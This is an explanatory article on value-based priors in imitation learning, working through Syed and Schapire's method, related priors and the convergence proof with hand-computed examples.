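# Value-Based Priors in Imitation Learning: How They Work, What Is Proved, and When a Learner Can Surpass Its Demonstrator

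## Learning from demonstrations, and where assumptions about rewards come in

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from a record of someone else acting, such as a pilot's control movements, chess players' moves, or experts' written answers to questions. Whoever produced the record is the demonstrator, also called the expert, mentor or teacher. The system is the learner, also called the apprentice or imitator. Because records are limited, the learner eventually meets a situation for which it has no example. It can then rely on a belief about what the demonstrator is trying to achieve. *Imitation Learning with a Value-Based Prior* (Syed and Schapire, 2012), which presents work from 2007, gave one such belief a mathematical form. Its value-based prior is the assumption that the demonstrator probably behaves in a way that would earn a high reward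 in a rough model of the task.

A reward is a number that scores what happens at each moment of a task. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative to imitation, uses no demonstrations. The system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. Someone must first write the reward function, which is harder than it looks. In the doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, Syed (2010) tried to make a simulated car drive fast on a three-lane highway without hitting other cars. Syed assigned 10 points per time step for high speed, 5 for medium speed and minus 100 for a collision. The car drove fast and hit nothing, but it spent all its time off the road. When Syed added a penalty of 50 for leaving the road, the car returned to the road but hit another car about every two seconds. Only the fourth set of numbers produced acceptable driving. With a real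 car, each failed attempt would have been a crash, which is a good reason to learn from a competent driver instead.

### A task small enough to check by hand

In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) work through an example with three states and two actions, modeled on simulated walking and hopping robots. We can describe it as a hopping robot with two upright postures, A and B, and a third state in which it has fallen. At each step the robot either hops or lurches. A hop from an upright posture earns a reward of 1 and leaves the robot upright, in A or B by chance. A lurch earns nothing and knocks the robot over, and a fallen robot stays down and earns nothing more. The robot starts in A or B with equal probability, and the task lasts two steps.

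The example is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that, once the current state is known, earlier history gives no further information about what happens next. The horizon, H, is the number of steps, which is 2 here. A policy π gives the probability of taking each action in each state, and these probabilities may differ from step to step. The value of a policy, V(π), is the average total reward it earns.

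A robot that always hops has a value of 2. One that tosses a fair coin between hopping and lurching earns 1/2 on average at the first step. It is still upright at the second step with probability 1/2, so it earns another 1/4 on average there, for a value of 0.75. The probability of finding the robot in a given state at a given step is the policy's state occupancy. The value can also be computed by multiplying the probability of each state-action pair at each step by its reward and adding up the results. Two policies that give every state-action pair the same probability at each step therefore have the same value, whatever the rewards are. Many papers let the task run indefinitely and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1, to keep the total finite.

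### Behaviour cloning as counting

The simplest way to imitate is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to the recorded pairs of states and actions and makes no use of rewards. The fitting criterion is usually likelihood, the probability that a policy would have produced the record. For one recorded run, or trajectory, that probability is a product: the chance of the starting state, the chances of each transition, and the policy's probabilities for the actions in the record. Only the last group depends on the policy. Taking logarithms and adding over all trajectories gives

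log P(D | π) = Σ K(s, a, t) · log π(a | s, t) + a constant,

where D is the record, K(s, a, t) is the number of times the demonstrator took action a in state s at step t, and the sum runs over all states, actions and steps. The learner can maximise this for each state and step separately. The probabilities in a state must add up to one, and at the maximum the ratio of K(s, a, t) to π(a | s, t) is the same for every action the demonstrator took there; otherwise, shifting a little probability between two actions would raise the sum. The solution is therefore the observed frequency:

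π(a | s, t) = K(s, a, t) / Σ K(s, a′, t), with the sum over all actions a′.

Suppose the robot's demonstrator always hops and provides two trajectories. Both start in posture A, then one stays in A for the second step and the other moves to B.

| State and step | Visits in the record | Hops | Cloned probability of hopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, step 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B, step 1 | 0 | 0 | undefined (0/0); 1/2 by convention |
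| A, step 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, step 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The cloned policy is right in three rows out of four. But the robot starts in B half the time, and when it does, it lurches half the time, so with probability 1/4 it falls immediately and gets neither reward. The cloned policy's value is therefore 1.5, compared with the demonstrator's 2.

The data do not favor the convention of choosing at random in unvisited states over any other choice, because the probability of the recorded demonstrations does not depend on what a policy does in states they never reach. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that if the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, all policies that copy every recorded action therefore have equal likelihood, and maximum likelihood provides no rule for choosing among them. Estimates are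 also unreliable in states with few visits. If a demonstrator hops 70% of the time in some state, a single visit yields an estimate of either 100% or 0%.

One mistake can also lead to others, because it may take the learner into states the demonstrator never entered. Rajaraman and colleagues argue this informally, using a learner that errs with probability ε at each step and earns no reward from its first error onward. If that error comes at step t, the learner loses the rewards of all H − t + 1 remaining steps, so its expected loss grows roughly with εH², up to a ceiling of H. With a horizon of 100 and an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected loss is about 4.9 points out of 100, compared with 0.1 if each error lost only the reward for its own step.

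In larger tasks, a neural network replaces the table of counts. It applies what it learned in one state to similar states, but it has no evidence to guide it in states far from those in the demonstrations. Xu and colleagues used behaviour cloning to control a simulated one-legged robot from a single demonstration. The learner's total reward fell short of the demonstrator's by 2.6 points over 100 steps and by 6,241 over 2,000, so the loss per step rose about a hundredfold. However, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) rescaled the total reward to the same range at every task length and found that the gap did not grow with length in one simulated walking task and one Atari game.

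Where more demonstrations are available, training on them is the obvious way to improve a learner's performance. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) reports that one robot-hand controller's success rate at normal speed rose from 0.27 with 50 demonstrations to 0.44 with 100 and 1.00 with 297, but its performance at double speed did not improve correspondingly.

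### What a prior adds

The standard Bayesian way to use knowledge from outside the record is to start with a prior, P(π), which assigns each policy a probability of being the demonstrator's before seeing the data. The likelihood, P(D | π), measures how well the policy accounts for the record. Their product, rescaled so that the total is one, is the posterior, the probability of each policy after seeing the data. The policy with the highest posterior probability is the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate, which the learner finds by maximising log P(D | π) + log P(π). If the prior is uniform, the second term is constant and the MAP estimate is again the table of frequencies.

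In the hopping robot example, the row for posture B at step 1 is empty because the demonstrations never visit that state. Suppose two candidate policies agree everywhere else, but in that state the first hops with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. The learner thinks demonstrators generally try to stay upright, so it gives the first candidate a prior probability of 0.8. With no visits to the state, both candidates have the same likelihood, and the posterior is still 0.8 to 0.2. If the data instead include one visit, in which the demonstrator lurches, multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the posterior for the first candidate drops to about 0.31. A moderate prior like this one determines which policy the learner favors where there are no data, but observations can override it. Overriding a very confident prior would take many more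 contrary observations.

In an unvisited state, a learner doesn't know which action the demonstrator would have chosen or what each action would do. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) distinguishes these two gaps in knowledge. Believing that the demonstrator seeks reward helps the learner predict the demonstrator's choice only if the learner has some idea of where actions lead. Syed and Schapire therefore express their prior through a complete MDP, the modelling MDP, which includes transition probabilities as well as assumed rewards.

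### Copying the demonstrator, or earning what it earns

The term "imitation" is used for two goals. One is to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, with success measured by how close the learner's action probabilities are to the demonstrator's. The other is to earn at least as much reward as the demonstrator, with success measured by the difference in value. Researchers do not consistently use different terms for these goals. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) lists "imitation learning" and "apprenticeship learning" as terms for the same framework, while Syed uses "imitation learning" for copying behaviour and "apprenticeship learning" for earning reward.

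Syed also describes how the roles of rewards and demonstrations depend on the learner's goal. When the goal is reward, the true rewards define correct behaviour, but the learner does not know them and uses the demonstrations as a hint about which behaviour earns high reward. When the goal is to copy, the demonstrator's behaviour is correct by definition, and assumed rewards serve as a hint about what that behaviour is. The value-based prior is meant for copying. One of its intended uses was to simulate customers of automated telephone services, so that designers could test a service without annoying real callers. A simulated caller who handled every conversation better than real callers do would not be useful for these tests.

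Other tasks do not require exact copying. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a system that learns to answer questions from examples of correct answers, as language models do in supervised fine-tuning. A mathematics problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording and punctuation. The learner needs to produce only one of them and does not have to match a particular expert's style.

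The choice of goal also affects what the learner has to assume. Proofs about behaviour cloning usually assume realizability, which here means that the demonstrator's policy is in the class the learner searches. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the true reward function is in a known, limited class. They show that this assumption is strictly weaker when the demonstrator is optimal, because it doesn't specify how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers.

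Maximizing likelihood can then fail badly, as a small example of theirs shows. Every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and the learner considers two hypotheses, that only 0 is correct or that both are. In fact only 0 is correct, so every demonstration shows 0. Both hypotheses fit the demonstrations, and a policy that answers 0 on the demonstrated questions and 1 on all new ones still has the highest possible likelihood, even though its new answers are all wrong. The hopping robot's empty row showed the same problem with unvisited states.

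Knowledge about rewards can enter the learning problem in three places:

- In a prior over policies, the learner gives more weight to policies that earn more in a modelling MDP, and the record then corrects this expectation.
- In a prior over reward functions, the learner starts with beliefs about what the demonstrator might want, updates them on the demonstrations, and derives a policy from the result.
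- With known signs of features, the learner treats the reward as a weighted sum of measurable quantities such as speed or collisions, and knows which of them are good and which are bad but not how much each one matters.

### What it means to surpass a demonstrator

A learner that treats every demonstrated action as correct copies the demonstrator's mistakes too. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the result as a performance ceiling set by the quality of the demonstrations. A learner surpasses the demonstrator when it achieves a higher value under the true reward, not just under its own estimate of the reward, which may be wrong. If the goal is only to copy the demonstrator, surpassing the demonstrator makes no sense, because any departure is an error.

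Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, define two thresholds. A learner goes beyond the demonstrator's performance if its expected reward is higher than the average over the recorded demonstrations, and beyond the best demonstration if its expected reward is higher than the largest total from any single demonstration. If three demonstrations earned 4, 6 and 11, the average is 7, so a learner with an expected reward of 8 meets only the first threshold. The second threshold is odd when outcomes depend on luck, because it compares the learner's average with the demonstrator's best result, and further demonstrations can raise the threshold but never lower it.

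Beating the demonstrator on some occasions is a much weaker achievement than either. In the robot-hand experiments at double speed, out of 100 starting conditions, only the learner succeeded from 11 and only the demonstrator succeeded from 42, so the learner's overall success rate was 31 percentage points lower.

When several demonstrators contribute to one record, the learner may also compete with the best of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it could sometimes play better than every player whose games it had learned from. Beating every player is a harder test than beating their average, which a learner could do by copying the strongest player.

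## A prior that favours high-value policies

Syed and Schapire start from the value V(π) that each policy π has in the modelling MDP, whose rewards the system's designer chooses. Their prior gives the policy a weight proportional to

exp(αV(π)).

The prior weight α sets how strongly value counts relative to the data. If one policy earns one point more than another in the modelling MDP, the prior gives it e^α times as much weight, or about 7.4 times at α = 2. At α = 0, the prior gives all policies the same weight, and the MAP estimate is again the table of observed frequencies.

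To find the MAP estimate for other values of α, the learner adds the logarithm of this weight to the log-likelihood of the record and maximises

Σ K(s, a, t) · log π(a | s, t) + αV(π).

The sum over counts is largest when the policy reproduces the observed frequencies, and the value term is largest when the policy is optimal in the modelling MDP. The estimate is a compromise between the two, and α sets their relative weight.

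The modelling MDP can be a rough approximation of the demonstrator's goals. For telephone conversations, Syed and Schapire suggest giving higher rewards to states nearer the end of the call. These rewards reflect the wish of both callers and operators to finish quickly, and the designer can set them without knowing how callers and operators do so. Using such rewards as the objective in reinforcement learning would be risky, because a system that maximised them might end calls by any available means. They are safer as part of a prior, because the recorded demonstrations can correct them. In a 2006 workshop abstract, Syed and Schapire assumed a reward function similar to the one the demonstrator optimises. In their 2007 work, they assume only that the demonstrator behaves in a roughly reward-seeking way, not that its behaviour is optimal in the model.

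### A penalty for low value

Strictly speaking, exp(αV(π)) is not a probability distribution, because its integral over all policies need not equal one. Syed and Schapire therefore remark that "penalized likelihood" may be a better name for what the learner maximises. Normalising it would not change the estimate, because dividing every weight by the same constant preserves their order.

If V* is the highest value that any policy achieves in the modelling MDP, then replacing αV(π) with −α(V* − V(π)) changes the objective only by a constant. The learner therefore fits the record with a penalty of α for each unit by which its policy's value falls short of V*. Statisticians similarly penalise roughness when they fit a curve to data.

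Syed and Schapire give no principled rule for choosing α, saying only that it should generally be larger when the demonstrator's policy has a higher value. The right α also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling α. A designer can hold out some of the demonstrations and choose the α whose estimate best predicts them. But this leaves fewer demonstrations to learn from, and a prior is most useful when demonstrations are already scarce.

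### One decision, worked by hand

Suppose the task is a single choice. In the modelling MDP, action A earns 0 and action B earns 1. The demonstrator chose A three times and B once, so behaviour cloning gives B a probability of 0.25. If p is the probability of B, the value of the policy is also p, and the learner maximises

3 log(1 − p) + log p + αp.

The slope is zero at the maximum, so 1/p + α = 3/(1 − p). With α = 2, this rearranges to 2p² + 2p − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is p = (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.366. The prior has raised the probability of B from 0.25, but A is still the more likely choice.

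Now suppose the demonstrator chose A 30 times and B 10 times. The frequencies are the same, but this prior raises the probability of B only to 0.260. The count term is ten times as large while the value term is unchanged, so the prior's influence fades as data accumulate. To keep the probability of B at 0.366, the designer would have to raise α to 20.

| Prior weight α | Probability of B after 4 choices | Probability of B after 40 choices |
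|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.366 | 0.260 |
| 10 | 0.736 | 0.303 |
| 100 | 0.970 | 0.736 |

Even at α = 100, A has a probability of 3% after four choices. The learner can never assign zero probability to an action that appears in the record, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

An action that does not appear in the record has no such protection. Let C be a third action, which earns 3 and which the demonstrator never chose. To see whether C gets any probability, consider what the learner gains by shifting a little probability onto an action. The objective rises at the rate K/π + αr, where K is the action's count, π its current probability and r its reward. At the optimum, as in behaviour cloning, this rate has the same value, λ, for every demonstrated action. Solving for the probability gives

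π = K / (λ − αr),

and λ takes the value that makes the probabilities add up to one. With A and B alone, λ is 3 + √3, or about 4.73, and the formula gives 0.634 for A and 0.366 for B, as before.

C's count is zero, so its rate is just αr, which is 6. This exceeds 4.73, so the learner gains by moving probability to C. The rates of A and B rise as they lose probability, and the movement stops when both reach 6. A then has probability 3/6 = 0.5, B has 1/(6 − 2) = 0.25, and C has the remaining 0.25. If C's reward were only 2, its rate would be 4, and it would receive no probability. C receives probability only if its reward exceeds 4.73/2, or about 2.37.

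Multiplying out the formula and summing over all actions gives λ = n + αV, where n is the number of observations and V is the value of the current policy. An undemonstrated action therefore enters the estimate only if its reward exceeds V by more than n/α, so being better than the demonstrated actions may not be enough. In the example, V is 0.366 and n/α is 2, so C would need a reward above 2.366. After 40 observations, V is 0.26 and n/α is 20, so C would need a reward above 20.26. This is sensible for a learner that aims to copy, because a demonstrator who has passed over C forty times probably doesn't choose it, however good the model implies it is.

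### Evidence from one state changes the estimate in another

In a task with several steps, the same formula applies in every state, except that the action's immediate reward is replaced by the policy's expected total reward after the action, multiplied by the probability that the policy reaches the state. Both quantities depend on what the policy does in other states, so evidence about the demonstrator's choices in one state can change the estimate in another. Syed and Schapire call this property "coupling".

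The example can be extended by adding a second choice after B, between D, which earns 1, and E, which earns 0. Choosing A still ends the task with a reward of 0. In both of the following cases, the demonstrator again chose A three times and B once, and α is 2. If the demonstrator followed B with D, the estimate gives D a probability of 1 in the second state, so B is worth 1 and its probability is 0.366, as before. If the demonstrator followed B with E, the estimate gives E a probability of 1, so B is worth no more than A and its probability falls back to 0.25.

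The prior's influence on the estimate in a given state also depends on how often the policy reaches that state. A mistake in a rarely visited state lowers expected reward only slightly, so the prior has little influence there and a few observations are enough to outweigh it.

### Policies of equal value

The prior weights a policy only by its value, so two policies with the same value get the same weight, however differently they behave. Suppose a demonstrator can walk around a table on either side and both routes are equally long. The prior does not favour the left, the right or any mixture of the two, so the demonstrations alone determine the estimate of how often the demonstrator takes each side. This is useful when the demonstrator has habits that rewards do not explain. However, the prior cannot correct for chance variation among equally good actions. After one demonstration on the left,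 the estimate is that the demonstrator always goes left.

### States without demonstrations

In an unvisited state, n is zero, so the counts have no effect on the choice of action. If the estimated policy has some chance of reaching the state, the learner chooses the best action in the modelling MDP, given what the policy does afterwards. If the modelling MDP for the hopping robot rewards hopping, the learner fills the one empty row in the robot's table with a hop, and the policy's value rises from 1.5 to the demonstrator's 2. If lurching earned more in total in the modelling MDP, the learner would choose a lurch, and the record would contain no evidence against that choice. If the estimated policy never reaches a state, the state adds nothing to V(π), and neither the prior nor the record determines the action.

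In a state with no observations, the MAP estimate gives the best action all the probability, however small α is. Suppose the choice is between A, which earns 0, and B, which earns 1. The MAP estimate gives B a probability of 1 whether α is 2 or 0.01. But if α = 2 and we average over all possible values of p, the probability of B, with weights proportional to exp(2p), the expected value of p is only about 0.66. The MAP estimate discards this uncertainty because it keeps only the policy with the greatest weight. This does no harm for a robot that needs to stay upright, but it may make a simulated telephone caller too predictable, because real callers in the same situation would not all do the same thing.

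### Three other ways to bias imitation with rewards

Before Syed and Schapire, Price and Boutilier (2003) combined rewards with a record of behaviour in *A Bayesian Approach to Imitation in Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner uses prior knowledge, its own experience and what it infers from watching an expert, but it does not aim to copy the expert. Price (2002) explains in *Accelerating reinforcement learning through imitation* that the observer watches others, whose rewards may differ from its own, to find out what its own actions can do in situations it has not experienced.

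Syed and Schapire describe the approach as using a separate Dirichlet prior in each state. A Dirichlet distribution assigns weights to possible sets of action probabilities, and its parameters work like imaginary observations that the learner adds to the real counts. In the version they used for comparison, the prior divides a fixed total of imaginary observations equally among the optimal actions in a state. Suppose the total is 2 and C earns 3 in the single-choice example. C is the only optimal action, so it receives both. The average of the posterior is then 3/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 2/6 for C. The result would be the same if C earned 1.5 or 300, because the prior depends only on which actions are optimal.

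The Dirichlet prior also gives equally good actions the same initial probability. With a total of 10 imaginary observations, each route around the table starts with 5. After one demonstration on the left, the estimated probability of going left is 6/11, and after ten such demonstrations it is 15/20. The prior helps if the demonstrator uses both sides, but if the demonstrator always goes left, it distorts the estimate until enough data have accumulated. Syed and Schapire also saw this effect in their simulated mazes.

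Another alternative comes from research on software assistants. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2007), Fern, Natarajan and colleagues built systems that watch a user, infer the user's goal and then help. In one test, the user walked through a grid of rooms to fetch wood, food or gold, and the assistant tried to open the right doors in advance. An assistant that learned the user's habits only by counting actions would be of little help at first, so Fern and colleagues assumed that users act nearly optimally. This assumption is plausible for simple but tedious tasks.

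Their prior uses Q-values. An action's Q-value is the total reward a person can expect after taking it and then acting optimally. The prior is a Boltzmann distribution, which gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of a constant times its Q-value. In a later journal version, Fern and colleagues turn these probabilities into imaginary observations by multiplying each one by a chosen total number of observations, and then add the real counts. This prior reflects how much the actions' Q-values differ, unlike one that divides the total equally among the optimal actions.

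The table below applies the methods to the record of three choices of A and one of B. The prior weight, the Boltzmann constant and both totals of imaginary observations are all set to 2. These settings are not on a common scale, so the useful comparison is how each estimate changes with the reward for C.

| Method | Probabilities of A, B, C if C earns 1.5 | Probabilities of A, B, C if C earns 3 |
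|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| Value-based prior | 0.63, 0.37, 0 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Dirichlet prior on optimal actions | 0.50, 0.17, 0.33 | 0.50, 0.17, 0.33 |
| Boltzmann prior | 0.51, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.50, 0.17, 0.33 |

Both rival priors treat each state separately, which is a weakness in tasks with several steps. In the example where B leads to a choice between D and E, the Q-value of B is 1 because it is calculated as if the demonstrator will then choose D. The Boltzmann prior therefore favours B even when the demonstrator has been recorded choosing E. Under the value-based prior, the value of B depends on what the demonstrator seems likely to do next.

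The rival priors, however, are much easier to use. Fern and colleagues calculate the Q-values once and then update the estimate by adding counts. Syed and Schapire concede that their own prior is "quite inconvenient to work with", and need an iterative algorithm to find the estimate. The Boltzmann prior also keeps some uncertainty in unvisited states. In the choice between A and B, it gives B a probability of 0.88 before any data arrive, whereas the MAP estimate under the value-based prior gives it 1. For a demonstrator who makes occasional mistakes, 0.88 may well be the better prediction.

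### Rewards as a reason to leave the record, and a penalty for doing so

The remaining method is not a prior. In *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning for Dialogue Policies from COMMUNICATOR data*, Henderson, Lemon and Georgila (2005) wanted to build a good flight-booking system from 697 recorded conversations between people and four existing systems. They first tried estimating from these conversations how much reward would follow each action, then always choosing the action with the highest estimate. The resulting policy almost never did what the recorded systems had done, so it led to situations unlike any in the data, where its estimates were unreliable.

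Their remedy was to assume a fixed reward, U, for ending up in a situation that the record does not cover. Suppose an action leads to a familiar situation with probability P, and the estimated future reward in that case is Q. The expected reward is then PQ + (1 − P)U, which equals U + P(Q − U). Henderson and colleagues show that P is roughly proportional to S, the estimated probability that the recorded systems would choose the action. The learner can therefore rank the actions in a state by

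S · (Q − U).

When U is very low, the differences in Q hardly matter, and the learner chooses the action that the recorded systems chose most often. Raising U gives the estimated rewards more influence. In the single-choice example, S is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. With U = −1, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.5, so the learner chooses A. With U = −0.2, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.3, so it chooses B. The choice switches at U = −0.5. If S is the observed frequency, C scores zero whatever its reward, because the recorded systems never chose it. Henderson and colleagues smooth their estimates, so every action has a nonzero probability.

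The hybrid method selects one action and does not estimate how often the demonstrator takes each, so it is suitable for running a booking system but not for simulating a caller. Even for booking flights, the estimated rewards did not help at first. Henderson and colleagues tested the system on simulated users and scored it out of 198 on how many booking details it collected and confirmed. The version that always copied the most probable action scored 114.2. Versions in which the reward estimates changed an average of one, two and five decisions per conversation scored 101.3, 100.6 and 96.0, respectively.

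The order was different in a later study with more data. *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning of Dialogue Policies from Fixed Data Sets* (Henderson, Lemon and Georgila, 2008) used 1,683 conversations and found that the hybrid method beat both pure copying and pure reinforcement learning. The study also increased the number of features describing each situation from 291 to 1,282, so the extra conversations may not fully explain the change. Still, a learner that has to estimate future rewards from the record needs data for that purpose too. Syed and Schapire avoid this need by having the designer supply the rewards, and accept the risk that the designer is wrong.

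## Computing the most probable policy, and what is proved about the result

For a single choice, the learner solves one equation. In a task with several steps, the choice probabilities in different states depend on each other, so the learner has to solve for all of them together.

Written out in full, V(π) is a sum over every sequence of states that the policy might pass through. With N states and a horizon of H, the sum has N^H terms, which is 10^20 for a task with 100 states and 10 steps. The Bellman equations avoid this by giving each state a value of its own. If V(s, t) is the expected total reward from state s at step t onwards, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, then

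V(s, t) = R(s) + Σ π(a | s, t) · P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, t + 1),

where R(s) is the reward for being in s and the sum runs over all actions and next states. At the final step, V(s, H) is just R(s). Syed and Schapire attach rewards to states rather than actions, but an action that earns 1 is equivalent to one that leads to a state worth 1.

The equations multiply two unknowns, the policy and the value of the next state. Suppose a reward of 1 requires two correct choices in a row, which a policy makes with probabilities p and q, so its value is pq. A policy that is never correct has value 0, and one that is always correct has value 1. The policy halfway between them, with p = q = 0.5, has value 0.25. A concave function would be at least 0.5 there, and concavity normally guarantees that hill climbing ends at the global maximum. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) includes a formal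 example of an MDP in which value is not a concave function of the policy.

### One time step at a time

Syed and Schapire avoid this difficulty by changing the policy at one time step, t, while holding it fixed at all the others. The probability of being in each state at step t depends only on earlier choices, and the value of each state at step t + 1 depends only on later ones, so both are constants. V(π) is therefore a linear function of the action probabilities at step t. The likelihood term is a sum of logarithms, which is concave, and adding a linear function keeps it concave. So any local maximum at step t is a global maximum, and the learner can solve the problem separately in each state.

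The algorithm starts from a policy that gives every action some probability. It updates step 1, then step 2, and so on to step H, and then returns to step 1. It stops when the objective has almost ceased to rise. An update at step t goes as follows:

1. Work forward from the starting states to find d(s), the current policy's occupancy of state s at step t.
2. For each state and action, compute B(s, a) = α · d(s) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, t + 1). This is the expected value of the action's consequences, scaled by the prior weight and by how often the policy is in a position to take the action.
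3. In each state, find the number λ for which the fractions K/(λ − B) of the demonstrated actions add up to one, where K is an action's count.
4. If no undemonstrated action has a B above λ, give each demonstrated action its fraction and the others zero. Otherwise, raise λ to the highest B, recalculate the fractions, and give the leftover probability to the undemonstrated action with that B.
5. Recompute the state values using the new policy.

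The equation for λ rarely has a closed-form solution, but the sum of the fractions falls as λ rises, so the learner can find λ by bisection. It starts with a lower and an upper bound on the solution. Let M be the largest B among the demonstrated actions. The lower bound is M plus the smallest count, where at least one fraction is 1 or more. The upper bound is M plus the product of the largest count and the number of actions, where the fractions add up to at most 1. The learner then repeatedly tries the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the solution.

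In the example with actions A, B and C, the counts are 3, 1 and 0, the rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and α is 2. The occupancy is 1, so the three values of B(s, a) are 0, 2 and 6. The search for λ runs between 3 and 11.

| Trial λ | Fraction for A, 3/λ | Fraction for B, 1/(λ − 2) | Sum | Next trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.429 | 0.200 | 0.629 | lower |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.933 | lower |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 1.250 | higher |
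| 4.5 | 0.667 | 0.400 | 1.067 | higher |
| 4.75 | 0.632 | 0.364 | 0.995 | lower |

The search converges to 4.73. Action C has a higher B value, 6, so the algorithm raises λ to 6 and gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the same as those found earlier by hand.

In a state without demonstrations, there is no equation to solve, and the action with the highest B gets all the probability. At the last step, actions no longer affect the value, so the estimate in any state the demonstrations visit is the observed frequency of each action.

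With S states, A actions, D recorded trajectories and a tolerance of ε in the search for λ, one update takes time of order

S²AH + SA(log A + log D + log(1/ε)).

Solving the modelling MDP with no demonstrations takes time of order S²AH, so the search adds little. A full cycle has H updates, but it need not take H times as long as one update. As the algorithm moves forward, the values of later states stay the same until it reaches them, and the occupancies need extending by only one step. An implementation that stores both can complete a cycle in roughly the time needed to solve the MDP, plus the time for the λ searches. Syed and Schapire report that "only a handful of iterations" were necessary in practice. In their pseudocode, an iteration changes a single time step, so for long tasks this figure makes sense only if it refers to full cycles.

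### Where the algorithm can stop

Syed and Schapire prove that the algorithm converges to a stationary point of the objective, where there is no upward slope in any permitted direction. The highest point is stationary, but so are lower peaks and some saddle points, where no change at a single time step helps but coordinated changes at two steps would. In their 2006 abstract, Syed and Schapire had said that the algorithm "locally maximizes" the posterior, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

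The algorithm can miss the best policy, as extending the example shows. Suppose C now leads to a second choice between D, which earns 3, and E, which earns 0. The demonstrator never chose C, so there are no demonstrations of D or E. The algorithm starts by giving D and E equal probability, which makes C worth 1.5 on average. The B of C is therefore 3, less than 4.73, and C gets no probability. At the next step, the policy never reaches the choice between D and E, so the occupancy there is zero, D and E both have a B of zero, and the update favours neither. Unless the algorithm breaks this tie in favour of D, it stops with probabilities of 0.63 for A and 0.37 for B.

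If the starting policy had instead given D a probability of 0.9, C would have been worth 2.7, with a B of 5.4. C would have received some probability, D would then have received all the probability in the second state, and the next cycle would have reached 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. This policy's posterior weight is about 19% higher. Updating the last step first would also have worked here, because the policy would have settled on D while C still had some probability. Syed uses that order in a later version for noisy records, but does not prove that it finds the global optimum. A practical precaution is to run the algorithm from several starting policies and keep the result with the highest objective.

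Methods that maximise reward alone have a similar weakness. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* explains that a policy that never visits a rewarding state has a gradient of zero, so small changes to it give no indication of how to improve it. The paper also proves that a nearly stationary policy is nearly optimal if it adequately covers the states an optimal policy would visit. The difficulty therefore comes less from the lack of concavity than from poor coverage. The proof concerns value alone, so it does not establish the same result for an objective that includes a likelihood term.

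### What the proof establishes

The proof relies on a general theorem about iterative algorithms. Zangwill (1968), in *Convergence Conditions for Nonlinear Programming Algorithms*, gave an early version, and Syed and Schapire cite the one in his 1969 textbook. It has three main conditions:

- All the algorithm's estimates stay within a compact set, which means that they cannot run off to infinity or approach a limit outside the set.
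- Some continuous function, here the objective, never falls and rises strictly whenever the current estimate is not a solution.
- The update rule is closed. Roughly, if a series of inputs approaches a limit and their updates approach another, then the second limit is a valid update of the first.

The third condition is needed because estimates can improve at every step without ever approaching the best one. Nomakuchi (2005), in *Does GEM Converge to MLE Under Wu's Conditions?*, constructed a sequence of estimates that starts at 1 and improves at every step, although the best estimate is 0. The steps shrink so quickly that their total length never reaches 1/2, so the estimates stay above 1/2. Syed and Schapire's algorithm avoids this problem by maximising fully at each time step.

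The paper compares its result to the usual guarantee for expectation-maximisation (EM), a method of fitting statistical models when some data are missing. The comparison reveals a small gap between the paper's theorem and its proof. The theorem states that the algorithm "converges to a stationary point", but the proof relies on Zangwill's theorem, which shows only that if any subsequence of the estimates approaches a limit, that limit is a solution. The whole sequence may not approach a single limit. Wu (1983), in *On the Convergence Properties of the EM Algorithm*, treated this as a separate question, and Noll (2026), in *Convergence of the EM algorithm via proximal techniques*, notes that EM estimates can cycle forever even when they stay bounded. The gap matters little in practice because the algorithm's stopping rule depends only on the objective, which must level off because it can only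 rise and cannot exceed α times the highest achievable value.

A more serious problem is the assumption that every maximisation ends in the interior of the set of policies, where every action has positive probability in every state and step. Syed and Schapire mention that Wu made a similar assumption for EM. Their update often violates the assumption, because it usually gives positive probability to at most one undemonstrated action per state. In the single-choice example, the assumption holds when C earns 3 but fails when C earns 2. Barring exact ties, it also fails in every state that the policy reaches but the demonstrations do not, which are the states where a prior is most useful. The proof in Syed's thesis makes the same assumption.

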